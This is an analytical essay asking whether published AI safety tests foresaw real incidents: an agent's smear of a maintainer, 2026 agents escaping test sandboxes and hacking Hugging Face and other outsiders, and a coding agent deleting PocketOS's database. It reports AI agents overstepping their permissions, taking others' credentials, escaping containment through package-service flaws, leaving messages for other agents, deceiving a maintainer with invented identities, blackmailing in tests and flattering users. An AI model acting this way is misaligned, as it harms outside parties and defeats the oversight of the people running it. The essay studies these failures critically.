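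The table compares the incident with the main scenario of the blackmail study, feature by feature.

| Feature | Blackmail test (2025) | MJ Rathbun (2026) | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One named model in each run | One of several, not identified | Unknown |
| Setting | Email at a fictional company | A real software project and a public blog | Only in that both agents could send or publish text without approval |
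| Trigger | Imminent replacement and a conflict over goals | Rejection of a code change | Only as "an obstacle" |
| Action | Private threat to expose an affair | Public accusation of prejudice | Only as "pressure on a person" |
| Apparent motive | To avoid replacement or protect a goal | To get the code accepted, or to answer a perceived slight | Partly |
| Harm | None outside the simulation | An attack on a real person's reputation | No |
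| Human role | Researchers built a scene that favoured blackmail but did not ask for it | The operator ran a combative agent with little supervision and denies ordering the attack | Partly |

It is hard to credit a particular system card with predicting the incident in the first row, because the AI Incident Database's summary identifies neither the operator nor the underlying model. A finding about Claude Opus 4 could have predicted that model's conduct here only if the model wrote the post, and nobody has shown that it did. The blackmail study is easier to connect to the incident because it tested models from several developers and its conclusion about them was more general.

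The actions differ more than the word "pressure" suggests. A blackmail threat loses its force once the secret is out. MJ Rathbun made no threat and published its accusations immediately. It may have been trying to change Shambaugh's mind through public criticism, or complaining with no further aim, both of which human contributors also do.

### Choosing the level of description

Whether the incident matches the test depends on how specifically they are described. Both can be described as an agent pressuring a person who stood in its way. But the agent in the test did this by threatening to reveal an affair to avoid shutdown, while the incident involved no threat, no comparable secret and no shutdown.

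Other descriptions fall between these two. "An agent attacked someone's reputation to get a decision reversed" fits the incident well, if Lynch and colleagues are right about the motive, but fits the test less well, because the model there offered to keep quiet in return for its survival. "An agent used personal information as leverage" fits the test, but it is doubtful whether it fits the incident. Depending on the result they wanted, someone could use the first description in this section to claim a match or the second to deny one, without saying anything false.

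To avoid this, whoever makes the comparison needs a matching criterion, a rule for which features two events must share to count as a match. The right rule depends partly on what the match is for. A company choosing safeguards might ask whether the same measure would have prevented both events. Requiring a human to approve every outgoing message would have stopped the blackmail email and probably the blog post, so the two match for this purpose. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate in the test but would have been irrelevant to a post about gatekeeping.

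Someone testing whether the blackmail study had foresight needs a narrower rule for what counts as a match, because a very broad description would also fit many events that the study did nothing to anticipate. For example, agents that send rude replies or pester maintainers can all be said to pressure people who stand in their way. People commonly do this at work too, so the study shouldn't get credit for foresight every time an agent does it.

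### How close matches become common

The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller explained in *Methods for Studying Coincidences* (1989) that seemingly remarkable agreement is often unsurprising once one counts all the kinds of agreement people would have accepted. They called this the problem of multiple endpoints, and included in it the habit of treating close matches as exact.

Birthdays show how much the chance of a coincidental match depends on how close a match has to be. In a group of *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair shares a birthday with probability 1/365. The chance that no pair matches is roughly e to the power −*n*²/730, which falls to one half when *n* is about 1.2 × √365, or 23 people. An even chance of a match takes only 14 people if birthdays one day apart also count, and seven if birthdays within a week of each other count.

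Allowing more kinds of match has a similar effect. A group needs 23 people for an even chance that two share a birthday, but only about 17 if a match on a second, unrelated attribute with 365 equally likely values also counts. People who notice a match seldom mention the other attributes that could have matched.

The same reasoning applies to one test and one incident. If the seven features in the table are independent and each has ten equally common values, an unrelated test and incident have a one in 1,000 chance of agreeing on three features chosen in advance. The chance rises to 2.6% if *any* three or more of the seven will do, and to 35% if near matches also count, so that an unrelated pair agrees on each feature 30% of the time.

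These figures are only illustrative. Real features are not independent, and nobody knows how often unrelated tests and incidents match on them. But the comparison with MJ Rathbun involves both of the allowances that raised the figure from 0.1% to 35%. No one had said beforehand that the trigger and the action were the features that mattered, and each matches only when its description is broadened, from "replacement" to "an obstacle" and from "blackmail" to "pressure".

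### The case for a real connection

Defenders of the match can reply that the broader description predates the attack, since Anthropic published its definition of agentic misalignment eight months earlier, in June 2025. If the operator's account is true and the agent was trying to get its code accepted, the attack fits that definition fairly well, because it was a harmful act that nobody had asked for and that served the agent's goal. Using the definition as the matching criterion leaves a reader much less freedom to pick a convenient level of description, though the reader could still have chosen the narrower blackmail scenario instead.

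The circumstances also fit the study's results. Models in the study did not blackmail anyone when they faced neither a threat nor a goal conflict. MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh just after he blocked its work, and posted the link where he could have reversed the decision. An agent that published abuse about people at random would have been a much worse match. Anthropic had also expected the risk to grow as companies gave agents more to do, and Shambaugh points out that OpenClaw had been available for only about two weeks.

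The incident is also relevant to the complaint that the blackmail scenario was too contrived to matter. Lynch and colleagues write that the weight of a simulated failure depends partly on whether a similar set-up could plausibly arise in real use. At matplotlib, an agent with broad permissions met opposition from a person while nobody was reviewing what it published, so the kind of situation the researchers had constructed for their test arose in real use.

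Learning from an outcome can also be sound reasoning rather than bias. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have failed to systematically consider outcomes as possible evidence of how likely an event was beforehand. Fischhoff and Beyth make the same point with an urn that contains an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, an observer who began by thinking every mix equally likely should give the next ball a 50% chance of being blue. If it is blue, the observer should raise the estimate for later draws to 57%, but would be wrong to claim to have thought 57% all along.

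In the same way, the attack on Shambaugh should make people somewhat more confident that agents outside the laboratory turn on those who obstruct them, but how much more depends on whether the agent did it unprompted. Suppose the chance of at least one public case like this in a year is 30% if the tendency is general and 3% if it is confined to contrived tests. A case that was clearly the agent's own doing would then be ten times as likely if the tendency is general. Suppose also that, under either view, there is a 20% chance that some operator secretly orders such an attack. The probability of a case of unknown origin is then 44% under the first view and 22% under the second, a ratio of only about two. The more one believes the operator's denial, the closer the ratio moves back to ten.

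The soul file weakens the case less than it may seem to. A line such as "Don't stand down" would have made hostility more likely, but the instructions in the blackmail scenario also gave the model a goal to hold on to, and critics who softened those instructions saw much less scheming. In both cases a person's wording encouraged the model to persist, and the model apparently chose a harmful way to do so. On this reading, the incident supports the lesson that strongly worded goals can make agents hostile to people who get in the way, which is more specific than "agents may blackmail people".

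Researchers could test this using the agent's GitHub activity, which Shambaugh published and which covers its dealings with other projects. They could find every case in which a maintainer rejected its code and count how often it responded with a personal attack. If it received many similar rejections but attacked only Shambaugh, an obstacle alone would be a poor explanation, and something particular to that exchange would probably matter more. If it often attacked maintainers who rejected its code and rarely attacked those who accepted it, the resemblance to the blackmail study would be based on a pattern of behaviour as well as a single event.

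## Whether the warning came first and named what happened

In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each discovered that AI agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against outsiders without permission. An essayist soon argued that published test results had already described the danger, and in November California alleged in court that OpenAI could have foreseen the worst of the attacks. Both arguments depend on whether the evidence came before the incidents, and on whether it was about what agents *would* do or only what they *could* do.

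### Three failures with different causes

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into computer systems. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and tried to keep the test environment off the public internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. They found other people's login details exposed online and used some to get into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, apparently to find the answers to the test. An internal research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, did the rest.

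After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which a Claude model got into the real systems of outside organisations, a total of three. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise, but Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that its target was real.

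The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope. In the most serious of these, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

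Of the three incidents, only OpenAI's was an escape, as Ciaran Martin, the first chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents. A warning that models might break out of a closed test environment would have described OpenAI's incident but not the other two.

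### When each event happened and became public

News stories tend to date an incident by its disclosure, which can come months after the event. The table keeps the two apart.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| April | Earliest of Anthropic's incidents; first file left by an OpenAI agent in the package service | |
| 13 May | | AISI's results for a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview |
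| 26 May | OpenAI agents reach the internet through the package service | |
| 26 June | OpenAI agents gain administrator control of the package service | |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies its three incidents | System card for Claude Opus 5, with AISI's findings |
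| 25–28 July | Agents take 19 out-of-scope actions in AISI's test | |
| 30 July | | Anthropic discloses its three incidents |
| 4 August | | AISI discloses the 19 actions |

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, 11 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and the same day Anthropic identified its own three incidents. Whatever it says about hacking, the card could have warned the public about only one of these events, the actions in AISI's test, which began a day later.

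Staff at AISI and Anthropic knew the results somewhat earlier, since AISI had tested an early version of the model. Other findings about hacking ability were public well before July. In May, AISI announced that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed two simulated network attacks, one of which no model had completed before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). These findings are a better starting point for anyone who wants to show that testers had measured the danger in time.

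When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the attack, it cited an AISI evaluation of how well GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long hacking operations, and wrote that the incident implied such abilities apply in real-world settings. This is a more modest claim than foresight, because OpenAI used the incident to interpret the test and did not say that the test had predicted the incident.

### The case for "It was in the system card"

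Clayton Bax, writing as onyxdigital in *It was in the system card*, makes the stronger claim that testers had measured and named the capability behind the July incidents, and published their findings, before the harm occurred. Bax's main evidence is AISI's finding in the Opus 5 card, which Bax says described small targets with weak security, the kind that agents then attacked. The card also showed that Mythos 5 was the best of Anthropic's models at developing working attacks, and Mythos 5 later produced 17 of the 19 actions at AISI. Bax sets aside more reassuring assessments on the grounds that they were about other models. Bax concludes that nobody missed anything, and that the organisations failed to use what they knew when they decided how to contain their tests.

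The dates are the easiest part to check. Bax writes that Anthropic's incidents fitted a profile AISI had described "six days earlier". The card came out six days before Anthropic *disclosed* the incidents, but they had happened before the card came out. Bax also puts six days between the card and Mythos 5's actions at AISI, but those began one day after the card came out and ended three days later.

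AISI's test is therefore the only case in which the quoted warning came before the incident. The next question is whether the warning described what happened.

### What AISI had found

AISI judged that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security "where it has already gained access to the network". Bax quotes this condition once and leaves it out of every later summary of the finding. The condition matters because AISI tested the agent on simulated networks and gave it a starting point and an objective, so it never had to choose a target or find its own way in. The networks also had no active defenders. Opus 5 completed the easiest simulation in 8 of 10 attempts. It never completed a similar one with basic defences, though it got as far as step 22 of 23.

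The agents in July did much of what the simulations had left out. They picked targets nobody had assigned them and entered networks from outside. In the most serious sequence at AISI, the agent tried to deceive a person, which the finding does not cover.

Even if the technical details had matched, a capability finding would also have left out the most important feature of these events, which is that the agents hacked real people and organisations without permission. The testers had asked the models to hack, and a score for success inside a simulation does not measure whether an agent will stay inside it. AISI, which Bax credits with describing the threat in advance, wrote afterwards that it had not anticipated the extent and severity of the behaviour. It had given agents internet access so they could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against real people.

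Bax could reply that AISI had the finding and did not draw the conclusion, which is the failure the essay describes. But the conclusion also requires the premise that an agent able to attack a network may do so without being asked, and that premise has to come from evidence about conduct.

The Opus 5 card does contain some evidence about conduct, which Bax does not quote. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic had caught the model occasionally trying to get around network restrictions or safety filters and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. Once, after an accidental logout, an earlier version of the model tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. These cases resemble the July incidents much more closely than AISI's finding does, because they involve a model exceeding its permissions to finish a task.

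However, Anthropic did not present them as an alarm. It reported that such behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs) and did not think it reflected significant risk. It rated overall alignment risk as very low. Readers would have had to work out for themselves that a rate this low per completion can be substantial over a long task. If a test run contains 1,000 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of such behaviour, about 10% of runs will include at least one case. AISI saw out-of-scope actions in 8% of its runs, but the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence because they cover different behaviour under different conditions.

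### Equal ratings and unequal conduct

In the same finding, AISI rated Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 as similarly capable of attacking such networks. If that rating was the warning, it gave no reason to expect Mythos 5 to stand out, yet Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

Part of the imbalance comes from how often AISI ran each model. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35, and AISI's public summary does not name the other five models. But the rates also differ. Nine of the Mythos 5 runs (21%) included an out-of-scope action, compared with one of the Sol runs (3%) and none of the rest. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

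A later experiment gives a cleaner comparison. Anthropic put Opus 5 and a newer model, Mythos 5.1, through a simulated copy of a scenario in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates Anthropic called concerning. So two models that AISI had rated as similarly capable behaved quite differently. Anthropic is cautious about the result because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

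Bax cites other tests in the card to explain Mythos 5's prominence. In one, models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, Opus 5 in 52.4% and the older Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. In another, which asked models to find and exploit flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5 reached the top grade on 13 targets and Opus 5 on four. Mythos 5 also led on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out an attack in several stages, by 47.0% to 33.7%.

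The Firefox and open-source tests measure skill at exploiting difficult software flaws, which these incidents did not mainly require. The worst sequence at AISI depended on deceiving a maintainer. In Anthropic's three incidents, the models used basic techniques against weak passwords and unprotected systems. The most serious of these involved Opus 4.7, an older model. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the target in that case was easy for most leading models to exploit, so the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model.

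CyScenarioBench is more relevant, because a long campaign of deception does take planning. But Bax chose it already knowing which model's behaviour needed explaining. Each of the three models that AISI rated as similar comes first on something in the card. Mythos 5 leads on developing attacks, Mythos Preview was the only model to complete AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, and Opus 5 got further than any other model in the simulation with basic defences. If Opus 5 had produced 17 of the 19 actions, an essayist could have cited that last result as the warning. The card could be used to explain misbehaviour by any of the three models, so it gives little help in predicting which of them will misbehave.

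### The assessments that pointed the other way

Irregular published three assessments in the weeks around the attack. Bax dates them to 26 June, 9 July and 16 July. They covered GPT-5.6 Sol, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2. In Bax's summary, Irregular concluded each time that the model knew hacking techniques but had trouble sustaining a long operation. Bax argues that this reassurance concerned "the models that were not the problem", because Irregular had published nothing on Mythos 5.

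GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the attack, and OpenAI named it in its first disclosure, three days before the Opus 5 card came out. According to the technical report, one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production machine, and others copied or read data they had no right to see. Sol also took the two actions at AISI that Mythos 5 did not. If Bax's dates are right, the assessment of Sol was made public about two weeks before the attack, and it pointed towards less danger.

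Irregular may still have been partly right. The internal research model did most of the work at Hugging Face, and the Sol agent that ran code there was repeating a technique another agent had developed. This is consistent with Sol having the skills but being weaker at running a campaign. It also suggests that testing models one at a time can miss a risk, because an agent that cannot plan a long attack may be able to join one that other agents have planned.

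On 10 July, the public record included AISI's results from May, but also Irregular's doubts about Sol. A fair account of whether the attack was foreseen has to include both.

The practical part of Bax's argument holds up better. AISI accepts that it judged open internet access a reasonable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as abilities improved. Anthropic says careful checks of the internet connection before testing could have prevented its incidents. Rising capability scores were a good reason to tighten containment, whether or not anyone expected an agent to misbehave.

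### A closer precedent from April

An earlier demonstration resembles the Hugging Face attack more closely. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an April test in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went further and built a route to the wider internet.

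The test took place about three months before the attack. It concerned conduct as well as ability, since the model did more than the researcher had asked. But the researcher had told the model to escape, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped to finish a different task. The models also came from different companies. The test therefore deserves some credit for showing that a leading model could leave a closed environment and keep going, but it gave no indication that agents would do this unprompted or attack another company after escaping.

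Hugging Face made a much broader claim on 16 July, when it wrote that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. It did not yet know whose agent was responsible. The phrase fits a criminal's hacking agent just as well as one that got out of a test environment, so the forecast would have seemed to match in either case.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In an allegation quoted by the L.A. Times, the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state puts at least as much weight on how OpenAI ran its tests as on the models' dangerous capabilities.

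California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed evidence of agents getting out of the test environment before the Hugging Face attack, while assuring the public that it kept its tests under strict control, CBS News reports in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In one alleged case, in June 2026, OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta also points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. That shows the company took the general danger seriously, but a warning that old and broad would fit almost any attack involving AI.

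KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had disclosed 27 such incidents by the time of the suit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The total alone is weak evidence of foreseeability, because only incidents before 11 July could have warned OpenAI about the attack. At least one alleged incident came later, on 20 September, when an agent is said to have left its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot.

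Other states had made a similar argument sooner. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's wrote to OpenAI that it had been "on notice of the risks" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Their letter relied on press reports that an agent had left notes explaining how other agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

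OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the California suit seemed to target one company for a problem that all the major AI labs had found. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes a fuller statement, in which he added that OpenAI had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Most of this concerns what OpenAI did after the attack. The point about other labs could help OpenAI show that its practices were normal for the industry. But Anthropic started looking for its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, so those incidents don't show what OpenAI could have expected in early July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

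### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

Some of the best evidence for the state's position is in OpenAI's technical report. On 8 May, an agent in a training run faced a task it could not complete without internet access, so it tried to get online through the package service but failed. Within days, other agents were using the same service to leave one another messages asking for missing files. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and around the same time an internal team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access.

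A month later, agents in a hacking evaluation gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff who investigated linked it to the evaluation and to agents using the service as a message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it crashed. Responders then found the takeover, disconnected the service, revoked the agents' login details and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again early the next day.

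The table compares these events, and AISI's finding about Opus 5, with the attack.

| Feature | AISI's finding on Opus 5 | Earlier events at OpenAI | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | An early version of Opus 5 | Several agents, including some running the internal research model | The internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Environment | Simulated company network | OpenAI's research environment | OpenAI's research environment |
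| Way out | None needed | Flaws in the package service | Another flaw in the package service |
| Apparent aim | To complete the assigned attack | To get missing files or solve a test | To find test answers |
| Use of Hugging Face | None | Used exposed login details to search for files and create pages | Broke into production systems |

The earlier events match the attack on most of these features, even if the descriptions aren't broadened. They are also a different kind of evidence from a capability score, which estimates how often an agent succeeds at an attack that testers have set up for it. To predict a real incident from that score, one also has to guess how often an agent will try something similar unasked, whether its surroundings offer a way out, and whether anybody will stop it. By 5 July, OpenAI's agents had already tried something similar unasked, the package service had let them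 through, and the staff who saw part of the activity in June had let the run continue.

Events of this kind allow a rough forecast. The package service had at least two serious breaches, on 26 May and 26 June, in the 11 weeks between the first stray file and the repair. At that rate, with no change to the system, the chance of another within a month would be about 50%. This figure counts breaches that investigators identified afterwards, but a model's score on a simulated network does not support any similar estimate.

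OpenAI's best defence is probably that it did change the system. Its engineers had closed the known flaws, and the agents escaped in July through a separate one that nobody knew about. As far as the company knew, the earlier breaches had not led to a break-in at another firm. On this view, another escape was foreseeable, but an attack on Hugging Face's production systems was much less so. But the agents had already moved from one flaw to another when a task required it, so there was little reason to expect them to stop looking for others.

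Hindsight affects this evidence too. Investigators picked these events out of the logs after they knew what to look for, and OpenAI writes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". Alerts are also harder to interpret in a hacking test than elsewhere because, according to Irregular, the ordinary, permitted activity in such a test looks like an attack to most monitoring tools.

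It therefore helps to separate what the logs contained from what people knew. Possibly nobody read the message of 12 May until months later. But before the attack, staff saw the forbidden internet access in May, investigated the alert in June and found the takeover on 5 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board. That may excuse those individuals, but a court could still ask why the information had not reached them. It would have to avoid letting its knowledge of the attack bias its answer.

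None of this was public before the attack, so it does not support the claim that a published evaluation foresaw the attack. It is evidence about what one company could have expected.

### The warning about GPT-4o

In an earlier episode at OpenAI, the warning was private and vague. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users found it had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and endorsed even unwise things they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

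OpenAI explained what had happened in its May 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The results of its formal tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version beforehand seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results and the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

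There is little reason to doubt that the testers called the update "slightly off", since admitting this made OpenAI look worse by showing that it had gone ahead despite their unease. It is less clear that the remark was a prediction, because it would have fitted a rude, evasive or long-winded update just as well as one that flattered people. The public also learned of the remark only after the failure, when everyone involved knew which of the testers' comments had turned out to matter.

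Outsiders cannot work out how often testers are also uneasy about updates that cause no trouble, because a company has no particular reason to publish a tester's doubts about an update that everyone liked. If testers are uneasy about nearly as many good updates as bad ones, their unease is weak evidence of a problem, just as a test that draws harmful behaviour from most models is a poor guide to which of them are dangerous.

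The same difficulty applies to a recollection about the Hugging Face attack. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one focus of the job had been what would happen once models could cheat their way through the infrastructure around them. This describes the attack far better than "slightly off" describes flattery. A dated memo from that time would make it one of the more impressive warnings, particularly if the memo also included the dangers Herbert-Voss worried about that never materialised.

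## Warnings in the same report that matched no incident

A warning that came true is weaker evidence of foresight if it was one of many, which is why the foresight claim needs its fourth premise. Checking that premise requires reading the parts of a report that nobody quotes after an incident. One example is Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in early February 2026, 11 weeks before a coding agent running the model deleted a company's live database.

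### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

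The agent found a mismatch in some login details and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete data. Railway's interface carried out the request without requiring confirmation. The whole process took nine seconds and removed the live database that customers relied on, along with the backups stored in the same volume.

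The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). Drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the Saturday helping those firms rebuild their records from payment histories and emails. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered all the data and changed its interface so that users can undo a deletion for 48 hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* mentions the recovery, while the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss".

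When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Futurism's *Claude AI deletes company database* cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation, which may be wrong.

The cause affects which warning the incident could match. If the agent's explanation is right, it overstepped by taking the token and deleting something nobody had mentioned, but it destroyed the production data by mistake, so a warning about overstepping would describe only part of what went wrong. The AI Incident Database's automatic classification lists the event as unintentional, under lack of capability or robustness.

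### Evidence for both sides in one card

The warning came first. The abstract of Anthropic's original card already reported "overly agentic behavior", and the corrections of 6 and 10 February concerned other things, such as a benchmark's name and a mistyped score.

The passage closest to the incident describes Anthropic staff trying out early versions of the model. One of them asked it to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched for a token instead of asking the user to log in, found one that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it. In another case, it found a token for the messaging service Slack and posted in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic then had another model review about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in internal coding work, which turned up occasional similar cases.

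The card also reports tests of computer use, where the model operates programs through their windows and menus. The testers made each task impossible and watched for workarounds the user probably did not want. When asked to forward an email that did not exist, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. Unlike earlier models, it used such workarounds even when the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, discouraged them.

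Other passages in the card were reassuring. It reports that in a new set of more than 100 coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 was "more consistently cautious" than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, about risky actions on infrastructure, and gives "nuking data volumes" as one of two examples. It adds that the model checks preconditions before it runs commands, which the agent at PocketOS said it had failed to do.

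The table sets passages from the card beside each thing the agent did.

| What the agent did at PocketOS | Passage that suggests it would | Passage that suggests it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Used a token from an unrelated file | Used another person's GitHub token during internal trials | Slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to exploit planted shortcuts, such as exposed credentials, in computer-use tests |
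| Acted without asking | Took risky actions without permission in coding and computer use | Better than Opus 4.5 at spotting when instructions conflict with what the user needs |
| Deleted a data volume | Destroyed a user's existing changes to some code during internal trials | More cautious than Opus 4.5 about "nuking data volumes" |
| Went ahead despite its rules | Found unwanted workarounds in computer-use tests even when told not to | Noticeably safer in coding tests after extra prompting |

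The card doesn't fully support the claim that Anthropic foresaw the deletion, or the claim that its tests had ruled it out, even though someone could accurately quote the middle column for the first and the right-hand column for the second. "More cautious than Opus 4.5" only compares two models, and a model can be more cautious than its predecessor and still delete a database. The finding about workarounds came from clicking through programs, whereas the agent at PocketOS sent a typed command. For coding, Anthropic reported that better prompting could fix some of the problem and changed its own coding tool, Claude Code, accordingly, but PocketOS was using Cursor.

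The token finding is a much better match. In both cases the model lacked access, searched for someone's credentials and used them without asking. During the trials it used the tokens to finish its assigned task, but at PocketOS it used one to delete something that was not part of the task. The card therefore described fairly well how the agent got access, but gave little indication of what it would do with that access.

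Part of the difficulty is that the card lists such behaviour without explaining it. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the card, criticises it for giving no root cause analysis of the model taking tokens, sending unauthorised emails and taking risky actions. If the model takes tokens because it treats clearing any obstacle as part of the task, deleting a volume to clear an obstacle looks like the same behaviour. If it takes them because it misjudges who owns what, the two are less closely related.

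The card also gives mixed evidence on whether Opus 4.6 misstates how much work it has finished. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 did this more often than Opus 4.5 in live conversations, but less often when both models were given old conversations that had gone wrong and answered them again. If an agent running Opus 4.6 had falsely reported that a job was done, people could again have quoted the card to argue either that it foresaw the incident or that it didn't.

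### Counting the warnings

The card has three lists that are easy to count. The first has 11 kinds of concerning behaviour that Anthropic saw at least a few times while training the model. The second has 21 measures of possible problems from Anthropic's automated audit, in which one model tests another in hundreds of scenarios and a model grades the results. The audit also has eight measures of good qualities, such as warmth, which are not counted here. The third list has seven common problems that Anthropic found in real conversations with Claude. The token finding is on none of these lists, and adding it makes 40 entries.

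A strict match is an incident that names Opus 4.6, came after the card, and included the act the entry describes as a central act. A loose match can involve any Claude model and needs only the same general type of behaviour. The incidents come mainly from two of the AI Incident Database's listings, *Anthropic* and *Claude*.

| Part of the card | Strict match | Loose match only | No match found |
|---|---|---|---|
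| Training review (11) | Using tools more freely than asked | Hallucinations; failing to report malicious instructions hidden in tool results | Made-up data; overconfident answers; helping with likely misuse; premature claims of success; claiming to have used tools that failed or were never called; misreporting tool results; unacceptable sexual content; distressed reasoning |
| Audit measures (21) | None | Misaligned behaviour in general; ignoring explicit constraints; deceiving users | Cooperating with misuse; deceiving users on instruction; obeying harmful system prompts; being swayed by a faked conversation history; refusing too much; refusing safety research; sycophancy; encouraging delusions; evasiveness; whistleblowing; sabotaging an institution's decisions; self-preservation; self-serving bias; intent to sabotage; indirect signs of misalignment; inconsistency; unfaithful reasoning;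 suspecting a test |
| Problems in real conversations (7) | None | Invented facts | Giving way on ethics over a long conversation; flip-flopping; hostility; false statements about its abilities; misstating finished work; over-enthusiasm |
| Token finding (1) | Taking credentials it found | None | None |

Two of the 40 entries strictly match an incident, which is PocketOS in both cases. Under the loose criterion, eight entries match and 32 have no recorded incident.

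Two of the extra matches come from one incident, in which a teenage hiker in British Columbia needed a helicopter rescue after reportedly following Claude's directions. They count only if the rescue happened after the card came out, which this tally assumes. Another match comes from February 2026, when someone hid instructions in a report to the coding project Cline, reportedly exploited its Claude-powered workflow, and obtained credentials for publishing Cline's software. The entry on deceiving users matches the deception in AISI's July test, but only if a maintainer counts as a user.

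The other two come from PocketOS. Ignoring explicit constraints could arguably count as a strict match, since the agent said it had broken its rules. But the rule it quoted against destructive commands was about git, a tool for managing versions of code, and the agent itself extended it to databases when explaining the deletion.

An incident must also come after the card's release to count as a match. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-linked group had used Claude Code for espionage. This would fit the entries on misuse well, but it happened before the card came out. Ignoring the dates would raise the loose total to at least ten.

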